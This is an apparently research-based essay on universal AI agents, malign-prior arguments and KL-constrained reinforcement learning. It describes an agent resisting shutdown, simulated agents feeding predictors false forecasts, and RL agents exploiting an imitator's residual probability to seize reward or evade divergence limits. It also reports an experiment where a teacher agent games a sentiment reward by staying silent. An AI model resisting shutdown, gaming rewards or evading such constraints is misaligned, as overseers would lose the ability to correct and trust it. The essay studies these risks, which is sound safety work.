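If the problem is that the agent never tries other actions, designers could make it explore. The usual goal is asymptotic optimality, meaning the agent's expected future reward approaches the best it could achieve from its current position. Leike discusses two agents that meet versions of this goal whichever universal prior they start with.

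BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and otherwise acts like AIXI. The threshold falls over time. BayesExp's average shortfall tends to zero, provided the period it plans for does not grow too fast.

The alternative is Thompson sampling, where the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while and then draws again. Leike proves that its expected shortfall tends to zero. Under his version of the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.05, about one draw in twenty is an environment without the threat of hell. If the best policy for that environment departs from π and the agent then receives a reward, the reward rules out all the environments with that threat at once.

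Exploration can lose a lot of reward even when it is safe. Leike describes a choice between one option known to be almost the best and n unknown options, of which exactly one is slightly better and the rest give no reward. With 100 unknown options, 100 steps and a reward of 0.99 per step for the known option, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior stays with the known option and gets 1 less in total reward than it would from always choosing the best option. Thompson sampling keeps trying the unknown options and gets about 50 less.

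The larger problem is that some mistakes are irreversible. Suppose there are two doors, one of which leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Whatever rule it uses, there is a version of this world where it gets 0 forever. Asymptotic optimality does not penalise this, because once the agent is through the wrong door, all actions are equally good and any of them is optimal. It even encourages agents to enter traps, since any trap might contain something valuable. Leike, crediting the wording to Toby Ord, concludes that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

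Leike gets a stronger guarantee by assuming recoverability, which roughly means that an agent can regain most of the achievable value after a mistake. Under some conditions on discounting, Thompson sampling's average loss per step then tends to zero. Even a plain Bayesian agent learns to act optimally if its prior covers only certain simple worlds where every state remains reachable, and if it looks further ahead as time passes. If its prior covers all computable environments, as AIXI's does, or if it doesn't look further ahead over time, a dogmatic prior can still keep it from learning to act optimally. These assumptions are reasonable for a game that the agent can restart, but they exclude the irreversible accidents that safety guarantees are mainly meant to prevent. In some later proposals, a human mentor explores on the agent's behalf.

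### Universal agents that predict their own behaviour

Recent work on universal agents still uses exploration as the remedy. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that uses Bayesian prediction to forecast its own future rewards rather than model its environment. It picks the action with the highest predicted total, except that with a small fixed probability τ it acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that, with probability one, its shortfall eventually stays within a chosen tolerance. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can achieve this for tolerances below ¼. Adding random exploration gives a similar guarantee for Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that models both its environment and itself.

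The agent never stops taking random actions. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem allows a τ of up to one in 10,000. If one of ten available actions is always fatal, an agent with that τ will take it by chance after about 100,000 steps on average, even if it learned long before that the action is fatal. The agent still satisfies the theorem, because no later action could do better.

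The guarantee also requires a "grain of truth", a form of realizability. AIQI's prior must give positive weight to the true distribution of its own future rewards, which depends on its behaviour and therefore on the prior. Kim and Lee satisfy this requirement with reflective oracles, a theoretical device for handling such self-reference. They also show that AIQI can fail to learn from data generated by another policy, even when some agent could learn to act optimally from the same data. AIXI succeeds in all such cases. This is a disadvantage for AIQI if someone else is meant to do the dangerous exploring.

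*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that are part of the world they predict. Each hypothesis is a whole universe, including the agent's own policy, so the agent's choices are evidence about what similar agents will do. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the universal prior favours similarity. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other, this can lead an agent to cooperate with an exact copy of itself.

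If the prior has a grain of truth, the agents' predictions converge to the truth, and each agent's policy comes close to the best response to its own beliefs. The prior can still be dogmatic, because an agent with a dogmatic prior also responds optimally to its own beliefs and correctly predicts what it will see.

### Could a dogmatic prior keep an agent safe?

Theorem 7 applies equally to harmful and harmless policies. A careless or hostile choice of machine could make an agent follow a damaging policy, as long as that policy is expected to earn enough. Designers could also use the theorem to make an agent follow a safe policy, but if they can specify a safe action for every history, they can run that policy without AIXI. The construction is more useful if ν sends the agent to hell only for taking an action outside a permitted set. By the same arithmetic, AIXI then chooses the best action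 within that set as long as the best permitted policy is expected to earn more than 0.05.

This protection is fragile because it rests on a false belief. If a hardware fault makes the agent take a forbidden action and the agent then receives any reward, the weight of ν falls from 0.952 to zero. The agent becomes an ordinary AIXI, with no reason to return to the permitted actions. Random exploration, the remedy for a harmful dogma, would remove this protection in the same way.

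The protection may also fail when people try to switch the agent off. Suppose π includes accepting shutdown, after which the agent receives no reward. Once the order arrives, π's expected reward is about 0, well below the 0.05 that Theorem 7 requires. If resistance has a value of 0.5 under ξ, resisting is worth 0.048 × 0.5, or about 0.024, so the agent resists. It does so even though it believes hell will almost certainly follow, because shutdown gives no more reward than hell.

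*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines how an agent values its own death. The universal mixture includes programs that stop producing output, and no algorithm can filter them all out, so the probabilities of the next percepts can add up to less than 1. The missing probability is usually interpreted as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and study an agent that assumes the worst possible continuation.

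Interpreting missing probability as death or as ignorance can lead to opposite choices. In one of their examples, a cautious action gives a reward of 1 each time, and a risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by ½, and each later weight is half the one before. Always being cautious has a value of 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the risk has a value of only 2/3. If it means ignorance, always taking the risk has a value of 4/3, because the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, the lowest reward in this example.

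When 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation is as bad as death. A dogmatic prior could then be built from environments that stop after a deviation, and these would deter the agent as effectively as hell. Wyeth and Hutter also discuss an agent that ignores hypotheses that have stopped making predictions. This agent could avoid the problem, but it would still be deterred by an environment that explicitly gives a reward of 0.

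Wyeth and Hutter also let designers replace the reward with a utility function that can assign a value to histories that end. Shutdown on command could then be worth more than 0.05, so the theorem's condition would still hold when the order arrives. Designers would have to set that value carefully, as with the shutdown reward in Carey's games, because an agent that values shutdown too highly has a reason to seek it.

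## The argument that the universal prior contains manipulative hypotheses

The dogmatic prior depends on a strange choice of universal machine, and it traps agents that act. In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior could also mislead people who use it only for prediction, even with an ordinary universal machine. Some short programs in this prior simulate whole universes in which intelligent agents might evolve. Those agents could make their program predict our data correctly until a false prediction would change an important decision in their favour. Christiano called the prior "malign" for this reason. The argument remains informal, and people still disagree about it. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts on the subject from 2018 to 2025.

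### The premises

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a detailed exposition, which comes down to six premises:

1. The universal prior weights a program by its length and ignores how long it takes to run. A short program that simulates an entire universe therefore gets a high weight.
2. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent agents evolve and come to control much of their surroundings.
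3. Some of these agents care about what happens in other universes. They discover that their own physics is simple, and realise that any predictor with a universal prior has their universe among its hypotheses.
4. The program also contains a rule for reading data out of the simulated universe, such as the state of one location at regular intervals. The agents work out which rules are simplest and take control of the places those rules read.
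5. The agents look for predictors in other universes whose users are about to make important decisions. In the places they control, they reproduce the data that such a predictor has received so far, followed by a false continuation that serves their aims.
6. For at least some of these predictors, the resulting program is shorter than the honest one, which has to describe the predictor's world and locate its sensor there.

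Premise 6 sounds unlikely, because adding a universe full of agents ought to make a program longer. Xu answers with an imaginary programming language in which programmers have to type every letter ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. A program of 500 letters would take 5,000 characters. But the language also has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as ordinary code, so a programmer can write the same program in 544 characters: 40 for the name of the command, 4 for brackets and quotation marks, and 500 for the program. Going through a second language makes the program shorter, and simulating another universe might likewise give the shortest program for our data.

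For premise 2, Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. On a favourable machine, the rule takes about 4 bytes. Xu guesses that a starting pattern for intelligent life would fit in an 8-by-8 block of cells, which takes 8 bytes, and that a rule for reading the output would take 2 more. Allowing for error, Xu puts the total between 10 and 1,000 bytes. The 8-byte guess is the weakest part. People have found small patterns that grow forever and, in a variant of the game, small patterns that copy themselves, but nobody has found one that leads to intelligence.

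### A comparison in bits

Suppose the predictor's data comes from a camera on Earth. The table compares an honest program for that data with a manipulative one, using invented numbers.

| Part of the program | Honest (bits) | Manipulative (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A universe's laws and starting state | 150 | 40 |
| Where to read the data | 250 | 45 |
| The agents' decision to interfere | – | 15 |
| Which of the agents' targets to reproduce | – | 280 |
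| Total | 400 | 380 |

The honest program has to pick out the camera from everything else in the universe, including the insides of stars. The agents can ignore such places, because nobody there uses a universal prior to make decisions. They reproduce only data used in important decisions, so picking out our camera's data from their targets takes 280 bits instead of the 400 the honest program needs. This 120-bit reduction, known as the anthropic update, exceeds the 100 bits needed to specify the agents and what they do.

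Let h be the length of the honest program and a the number of bits needed to specify the agents. If a fraction f of the prior's weight is on data used in important decisions, agents who concentrate on that data save s = −log₂ f bits. The manipulative program then has length a + h − s, which is shorter than the honest one exactly when s > a.

A 20-bit lead gives the manipulative program odds of 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. While the agents reproduce the camera's data exactly, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same however much data the predictor receives. At the important moment, the predictor therefore assigns the truth a probability of about one in a million. The actual outcome then rules out the manipulative program permanently, but by that time the predictor's users may have acted.

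Such a mistake is compatible with the log-loss bound for Bayes mixtures. If an honest program is 400 bits long, the predictor's total excess loss is at most 400 bits. A mistake like this one adds about 20 bits of loss, so the bound allows twenty of them, and other programs may cause mistakes at other times. The bound also assumes that an honest program exists. Once people act on the predictor's output, the camera's future data depends on a calculation that no program can perform, so there may be no program that generates the data.

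Xu estimates that perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a machine on which the agents' universe has a short description, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Together these save 30 to 40 bits, less than the 80 bits (10 bytes) needed to specify even the smallest universe in Xu's range. The rest of the saving would have to come from how rare such predictors are. Xu guesses that it takes about a million bytes to specify that someone is making an important decision with a particular universal prior, which would easily be enough.

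But that figure counts raw information, whereas the comparison depends on compressed length. Our camera's data is one of the agents' targets, so f is at least 2⁻ʰ and s is at most h. If our universe has simple laws, h may be only hundreds or thousands of bits. It is then unclear whether s is greater than a, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

### Objections to the argument about the ideal prior

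Some objections would apply even to a predictor with unlimited computing power. One is that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to false predictions must be longer than one that stays correct. This is true if the code contains the switch. Xu replies that here the agents decide to switch, and they arise from the same short laws as everything else in their universe. The description gets longer only because it must pick out a civilisation that decides to interfere. If about one in 30,000 does, this adds the 15 bits in the table.

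The agents also have to control an output they can't see. Nothing in their universe depends on what the program prints, so they never find out whether they chose the right place. A rule that reads one cell from the beginning of time would print a lot of data before any agents evolved, and a rule that reads very fast might outpace anything they could build.

Xu replies that the agents can use many places at once and prepare their message in advance. A rule can also start reading very late and still be short, because some huge numbers have short descriptions. The honest program needs a complicated reading rule too, since it has to follow one camera on a moving planet. These replies show that the agents could control the output, but not that doing so takes few bits. In the table, the 45 bits include the agents' uncertainty about where to write, and the agents lose their advantage if the true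 figure is above 65.

If many civilisations try to influence the same decision, their efforts might cancel out. Xu thinks the simplest universe could still dominate, because each extra bit halves a program's weight, and rivals may care about different decisions. A hundred equally matched civilisations could also share the influence by each acting with a probability of 1%, a penalty of less than seven bits each.

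### Should a sound reasoner take simulators seriously?

Calling these programs manipulative assumes that the predictor is wrong to give them weight. Cole Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument on these grounds. He argued that if a sound method of reasoning gives weight to the idea that simulators control our data, then we should too, and there has been no attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) partly withdraws this objection.

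Wyeth now thinks that the universal prior leaves out our knowledge that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it. Under this prior, the data could just as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so data from a robot's camera is a surprising coincidence. A universe whose inhabitants simulate only decision-makers would explain that coincidence. Wyeth compares this reasoning to arguing that, because a thinking being is so much less likely than a rock, a god interested in thinking beings must have created the world.

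Wyeth also quotes an argument by Wei Dai, in which the simulators' universe differs from ours only in its starting state. A program for one simulated Earth is then about as long as a program for the real one, since each needs the laws, a starting state and a pointer to the right planet. If the simulators run a trillion copies, the copies together outweigh the original by a trillion to one, or about 40 bits. The simulators can also stop a copy after interfering with it and start a new one from the latest real data, so the copies' total weight need not fall, however long the predictor observes a normal world.

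Wyeth points out that a full description of a simulated world must also specify when the simulators step in. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so moments that are simple to specify become rarer over time, and the predictor should eventually learn that nobody is interfering. But this could take many years, and the possibility of interference could still affect its predictions around important moments.

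The argument also depends on demanding assumptions about the simulators. Their universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have plenty of spare computing power. They must care a great deal about influencing other universes, and may have to coordinate with rivals they cannot fully predict. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

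The sound-reasoner objection is therefore only partly right. A predictor can give simulators too much weight because it lacks evidence that we have. But giving it that evidence would not remove Wei Dai's trillion copies, and a predictor that expects to be in one of them may be reasoning correctly from its assumptions. Its advice could still be bad for people in the original world.

### A special case of a simulation argument

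Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, shows how this could happen without a universal prior. In the example, people ask a superintelligent oracle how likely their president is to approve, ten years from now, of how they handled a dispute with aliens. They ask this both for going to war and for giving in to the aliens' territorial demands. By any normal calculation, war would turn out better.

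But the oracle reasons that a short simulation of an oracle making an important prediction takes little computation, so there may be millions of simulated moments like this for every real one. It estimates that typical simulators' values are closer to the aliens' than to the people's. Such simulators would make the president regret a war in their simulation, so the oracle predicts regret. The people act on this prediction and give up territory, even though the simulators have no power over their world.

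Matolcsi says the argument uses the universal prior only because counting simulations makes no sense in an infinite universe, which may contain infinitely many simulated and real moments. These moments have to be weighted somehow, and one option is to weight them by description length. In Christiano's version, one simulation in an easily described place can therefore have the same effect as a million simulations that take few resources to run.

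In the story, the oracle and the people have different evidence. A farmer in the surrendered territory protests that nobody would bother to simulate a farmer's life in detail just to influence an oracle. This gives the farmer good reason to doubt the simulation hypothesis, but the oracle thinks the farmer probably does not exist beyond the one sentence it has heard.

Matolcsi thinks it was a bigger mistake to ask for probabilities without considering the stakes. Suppose there are a million simulated copies of a decision for every real one, but the real decision has a billion times the effect of each copy. The chance that the decision is real is only about one in a million, yet the real case accounts for 99.9% of the total possible effect. People who care about the total outcome should therefore act as if the decision is real.

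A comment on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* similarly argues that an agent with the correct utility function would give the real case its proper importance. But it adds that an agent that learns its utility function by inverse reinforcement learning depends on predictions about what a human teacher will do, so simulators who can corrupt those predictions can also corrupt the agent's goal.

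If Matolcsi is right, replacing the universal prior with another formula will not be enough, because any predictor that can reason about simulators might reach the oracle's conclusion. The general argument's weak point is that it depends on guesses about what other civilisations choose to simulate and why. The bit-count version depends on similar guesses, but it at least gives a condition that would have to hold, namely that s is greater than a.

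### Predictors that a computer can run

For the ideal prior, the main dispute is whether the manipulative programs are short enough to receive significant weight. It is also unclear whether a predictor that runs on a real computer would include such programs among its hypotheses.

The blogger nostalgebraist objected in 2024 that the agents face a similar limit. They live inside a program, so they can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who does, only people who use a computable substitute. They can influence that substitute only if it runs their own program among its hypotheses. The agents would then be simulating a machine that simulates them, and would fall further behind at each level. By the time they had simulated the moment when the predictor reads their output, that moment would be in their own past.

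A second difficulty is that people who need answers would choose a substitute for the universal prior that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is very slow. The agents therefore could not influence this practical predictor, although they could study it. They could influence the universal prior itself, but could not predict its use well enough to benefit.

One reply is that the agents can reason about things without running them. If ten experts advise a government, one of them can guess what will win the ministers' trust without simulating the government. The agents may also need only the camera's data, which they could calculate without running the predictor if its earlier outputs had not affected what the camera saw. Xu treats the amount of computation the agents would need as an open empirical question. That amount is roughly fixed, because the agents could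 use the same computation for many targets, and agents with abundant computing power could study simpler universes fairly easily.

In response, nostalgebraist argues that an idealisation is a reliable guide only if small departures from it have small effects, and doubts that this is true here. This doubt has some support, because Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that computable approximations to the prior do not always converge. A result about the ideal prior, whether reassuring or alarming, may therefore hold for some approximations but not others.

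Several people take the argument about the ideal prior seriously but doubt that it matters for real systems. Charlie Steiner titled a 2022 post "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." Xu suggests that the argument may be irrelevant in practice because the prior is so hard to compute. Matolcsi expects the more ordinary problems with building and using oracles to matter first.

Vanessa Kosoy disagrees in a review posted under Xu's essay. She argues that an AI system would be vulnerable if it favoured simple explanations, framed its hypotheses in terms of its own observations and actions, and could reason well enough to estimate what simulators want. Any sufficiently powerful system might meet these conditions, whatever prior it used. Kosoy thinks a robust defence would probably have to change the second condition, so that hypotheses describe the world without privileging the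 system's own viewpoint.

Another commenter replies that people rarely act on such reasoning, because concrete aims, such as helping the person in front of them, outweigh abstract theories about the universe. The commenter suggests building systems that stop and ask when the two conflict. Kosoy answers that a system that stopped at every small conflict would never do anything, while one that ignored small conflicts would still act on the manipulative hypotheses, because it would consider them astronomically more likely than the truth.

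### Time limits and speed priors

The universal prior gives simulated universes so much weight partly because it ignores running time, so an obvious remedy is to limit running time. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposes giving equal weight to all programs of a fixed length that run within a set number of steps. A version of the loss bound still holds for any predictor that fits within both limits. If the predictor has a description of K bits, the system's total loss exceeds the predictor's by at most about K bits.

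A time limit would probably exclude the honest program too, since simulating our universe takes an enormous amount of computation. Realizability would then fail, and the system would have to rely on fast approximations. The commenter thinks this is acceptable, because most of science relies on approximations too. Another commenter worries that the best program within the limits will itself be a general-purpose predictor, with its own prior and possibly its own goals. The loss bound does not rule this out, because such a program could predict very well on average and save its false predictions for when they would help it most.

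A speed prior penalises long running times instead of imposing a cutoff. In the version Xu describes, a program that runs for t steps counts as log₂ t bits longer, so doubling its running time halves its weight. In the camera example, the manipulative program loses its 20-bit lead if it takes about a million times as many steps as the honest one. This seems likely if the manipulative program has to simulate the evolution of a civilisation that then simulates our world.

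The penalty also applies to the honest program. If simulating our universe up to the present takes 10¹²⁰ steps, the penalty is about 400 bits, which doubles the program's effective length. A model that covers only the camera's surroundings takes fewer steps and may then receive more weight, but it will be wrong in places. A speed prior therefore lowers the weight of the true hypothesis as well as that of manipulative ones.

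Even then, manipulative hypotheses might survive. Xu notes that a universe with very fast agents could still dominate, and cites Evan Hubinger's argument that fast programs can contain slower ones. For example, a quick way to solve a classification problem might be to search for a neural network that solves it. Searching for a fast network could take longer, so the fastest method overall may produce a slow one, which leaves room for wasted and possibly harmful computation.

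*Some problems with making induction benign* argues that a program could take aliens into account more directly, without simulating them. It could contain a short, efficient reasoner that estimates the probability that aliens control Earth's data and predicts accordingly, like the oracle in Matolcsi's story. A commenter asks how the reasoner could know what the aliens would output without simulating them, and why an Earth under alien control would ever get more weight than an ordinary one. Wei Dai's trillion copies are a possible answer to the second question. As for the first, a rough guess at the aliens' aims might be enough to distort a prediction, though the manipulation would be less precise than Christiano described.

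A much harsher penalty on computation might work better. The same post reports Christiano's view that neural networks are probably benign if they have no weight sharing, meaning they never reuse a parameter. Every step of the calculation then needs its own parameter, so a short description can't produce a long calculation. But reusing parameters also lets many practical networks apply what they learn in one place to another.

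### Helping the honest hypothesis

Designers could instead make the honest program shorter. Another suggestion in the comments on that post is to let hypotheses refer to the predictor's own source code while adding little to their description length. The honest program could then find the camera by searching the world for a computer that runs this code. If this saved the same 120 bits as the anthropic update, the honest program would be 280 bits long, 100 bits shorter than the manipulative program.

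The simulators could respond by building many predictors with the same code and data as ours, then feeding them false data at the important moment. Most predictors that had seen our data would then be controlled by aliens. *Some problems with making induction benign* points out that aliens with enough planets could do this without simulations, by building physical replicas of Earth, which the post calls zoos.

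Designers might try to weight each predictor by how much of the universe its decisions affect, since a real Earth should have more influence than a zoo. But they would have to define importance before the system had learned anything about the world. If the definition overrated some worthless region of space, aliens could put their zoos in charge of that region to increase the zoos' weight.

Xu discusses another defence, in which designers choose the universal machine at random, for instance by using very precise historical data, so that the agents can't tell which version of the prior to target. Xu estimates that this would reduce the agents' advantage by a factor of a million to a billion (20 to 30 bits), enough to cancel the lead in the table. It would not work against simulators who can reproduce our history exactly, or who cooperate so that each targets a different machine.

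## Reinforcement learning constrained by a Bayesian imitator

The manipulative hypotheses in Christiano's argument can mislead a predictor's users only if they have substantial weight. Once another system optimises against the predictor, hypotheses with almost no weight can matter too. This can happen in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system to maximise reward. The rewards designers specify are usually imperfect, and a policy can score extremely well by exploiting the errors. Developers therefore often keep the trained policy close to a base policy, typically a model that predicts what people would write or do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this constraint becomes unreliable when the base policy is a Bayesian imitator of trusted people.

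### Limiting divergence from a base policy

The usual measure of closeness is KL divergence, another name for relative entropy. For a policy π and a base policy π₀, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log( π(x)/π₀(x) )

where the sum runs over everything the policy might do. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. Over a lifetime, the expected divergences at each step add up to the total.

If the base policy would produce some outcome with probability q, a policy that makes the outcome certain has a divergence of at least −log₂ q bits. This is about 30 bits for a one-in-a-billion outcome and infinite for an impossible one. But because the divergence is an average, a policy limited to 10 bits can still produce the one-in-a-billion outcome about 37% of the time.

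Other measures can be worse, such as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any event. A 1% limit on this distance would let an agent take an action 1% of the time even if the base policy never takes it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise expected reward become more likely, even if the base policy copies the trusted person perfectly.

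### The base policy as a prior

In practice, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward instead of setting a strict limit. Training then maximises

E[r(x)] − λ KL(π‖π₀)

where r is the reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy for this objective has the form of Bayes's rule:

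π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) e^(r(x)/λ)

The base policy is the prior, and the exponentiated reward acts as the likelihood. If λ is 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies an output's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An output with probability zero under the base policy stays at zero, and two outputs with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring outputs, so a language model would lose its variety even if the reward were perfect.

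The analogy with Bayesian inference is limited because a reward function can contain the same error throughout training, and that error enters the formula as evidence. Data from the world, by contrast, tends to favour the truth as it accumulates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the base policy as both a language prior and a trust region, because a learned reward is most reliable for outputs like those it was trained on.

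Even a perfect prior is sometimes not enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base policy. Suppose an overrated output has reward r, and a policy raises its probability from q to a still small p. This adds about p·log(p/q) to the divergence and p·r to the reward. With heavy tails, r can grow faster than −log q, so the most overrated outputs give the most reward per unit of divergence. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, which avoid this problem.

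Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models used KL regularisation, but practice has since become more mixed. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for language models, dropped the KL penalty because a model that learns long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied RL to a trillion-parameter model, kept it to stabilise training.

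### Close to the imitator, far from the person

A policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the person imitated. Suppose a trusted engineer never deletes backups. The imitator cannot be sure of this and gives deletion a probability of one in a thousand, and an RL agent copies the imitator exactly. The divergences are:

| Divergence | Size |
|---|---|
| KL(engineer‖imitator) | 0.0014 bits |
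| KL(agent‖imitator) | 0 |
| KL(agent‖engineer) | infinite |

Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Training an imitator keeps only KL(engineer‖imitator) small. Log loss heavily penalises an imitator for giving low probability to something the engineer does, but barely penalises it for leaving a little probability on something the engineer never does. The loss bound for Bayes mixtures limits the same divergence, so it does not limit how far the agent can depart from the engineer.

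### What happens after an unprecedented event

Theorem 1 shows how an agent can exploit this leftover probability. Trusted humans take the first k actions. The imitator, a Bayes mixture ξ with a universal prior over computable policies, predicts how the humans would continue. An agent then takes over and maximises a utility function U, such as the sum of its future rewards, while staying within a certain divergence of the imitator. Cohen and colleagues are interested in cases where near-maximal utility is a bad sign, for instance because the agent can get it only by seizing control of its reward signal.

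Now an event E happens for the first time. The theorem says that for any target v below the best achievable value, some policy will do better than v from this point on, with a divergence from the imitator of at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d bits

K stands for description length, and ξ(h) is the probability the mixture assigned to the history h so far. The constant d covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes's rule and a few "if" statements.

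The proof pairs each hypothesis ν about how the humans behave with a twin that behaves exactly like ν until E happens and then switches to a policy that beats the target. The twin's program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν. Before E, ν and its twin predict the same actions, so no number of demonstrations changes their relative odds. Leike's version of the dogmatic prior uses a similar pairing of environments.

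Added together, the switching hypotheses have at least 2^(−Δ) of the posterior weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is never more than Δ, so its average, the KL divergence, is at most Δ bits. (The printed theorem divides Δ by log 2. In nats, the natural-logarithm unit, the proof gives Δ multiplied by ln 2, so the printed bound is true but about twice as loose as it needs to be.)

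For example, suppose Δ is 100 bits. A weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, less than one in 10³⁰, would pose almost no danger to someone who simply ran the imitator. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects several arguments that advanced imitators of humans would pose an extinction risk. This is compatible with Theorem 1, where the danger comes from an agent that searches for high-reward behaviour the imitator has not ruled out. A KL constraint depends on the logarithm of the weight, so this behaviour uses only 100 bits of the agent's budget.

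Over a long lifetime, 100 bits of divergence is very little. An agent that makes harmless improvements on the imitator, at 0.01 bits per action, uses 10,000 bits in a million actions. A lifetime limit high enough to allow those improvements also allows the switch. A penalty has the same weakness. With λ = 1 and the divergence measured in nats, a switch of 100 bits reduces the agent's reward by about 69 units. If the switch earns an extra 0.01 units per step, the agent recovers that loss after about 7,000 steps. An agent whose task is not urgent can also imitate the base policy, without adding any divergence, until a suitable event occurs.

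### Why more demonstrations help so little

The number of demonstrations, k, does not appear in the bound. Demonstrations still help with events that have already happened, because they show what people did afterwards and count against hypotheses that predicted something else. The agent then has to wait for a new event, which may take more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest unprecedented event in the last month of someone's life with the simplest one in their second month.

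Their Proposition 2 shows that the description length of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses only the arrival of step T, which is unprecedented when it happens and takes about as many bits to describe as the number T. However late it is, there is a larger number with a very short description, such as 10 to the power of 10¹⁰.

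An agent may not run long enough to reach such a number, so the proposition is less alarming for a real system. But ordinary step numbers also have short enough descriptions. Any particular step among the first trillion takes about 40 bits to specify, plus a small overhead, and doubling the amount of data adds only about one more bit.

Cohen and colleagues describe their result as independent of k, but the term K(v·ξ(h)) can also grow with the data. They note that the target v can be adjusted to make the product a simple number. Rounding the product down to a power of two keeps at least half of the achievable value, and about seven more bits of precision bring it within 1%. If the history contains a trillion bits of information, describing the exponent takes about 40 more bits. This slightly weakens the claim of independence, but the safe limit on divergence still rises only about logarithmically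 with the amount of data.

### The cost of a broad prior

Realizability holds in Theorem 1, and the true policy may even have 99.9% of the posterior weight. The constraint still fails because data from before the event cannot distinguish that policy from one that matches it until the event and then switches. A broad class of hypotheses is more likely to include the policy people really follow, but it also includes these switching policies. The universal prior makes this worse because it gives the most weight to simple behaviour, and maximising a simple utility function is simple to describe.

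A narrower class that excludes sudden switches would make the imitator wrong about some human behaviour, because people do change what they do suddenly in new situations. For example, office workers who have never heard the fire alarm will stop typing and leave the building when it rings. Designers probably could not exclude only the dangerous switches without already knowing what people would do in every new situation. Cohen and colleagues instead propose using the imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which asks for help when it is uncertain.

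### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model they called nearly state of the art in 2024. The RL agent played a teacher in a conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. After each of the student's replies, a small sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the reply was. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

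The base policy was the same unmodified model. Ordinary per-token penalties were hard to tune, because the agent either ignored the penalty once it found a high-reward strategy or never learned one. The researchers therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits). They ran three experiments with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because its agent learned to get much less reward than the others.

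The agents learned to leave the teacher's turns blank. The student then tended to reply with a blank too, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The first few blank turns used up much of the budget, but they also made the base model assign a higher probability to further silence, so continuing used very little of what remained. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could not stay silent as reliably.

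GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the policy that had been optimised less:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

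Doubling the length of the conversation without changing the total divergence budget halved the average divergence per token. Yet blank turns remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track total divergence, since behaviour can change permanently even when the average per token is low.

They also argue that the agents were further from real teachers than from the imitator. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. This is a plausible guess about the training data, but they did not measure it.

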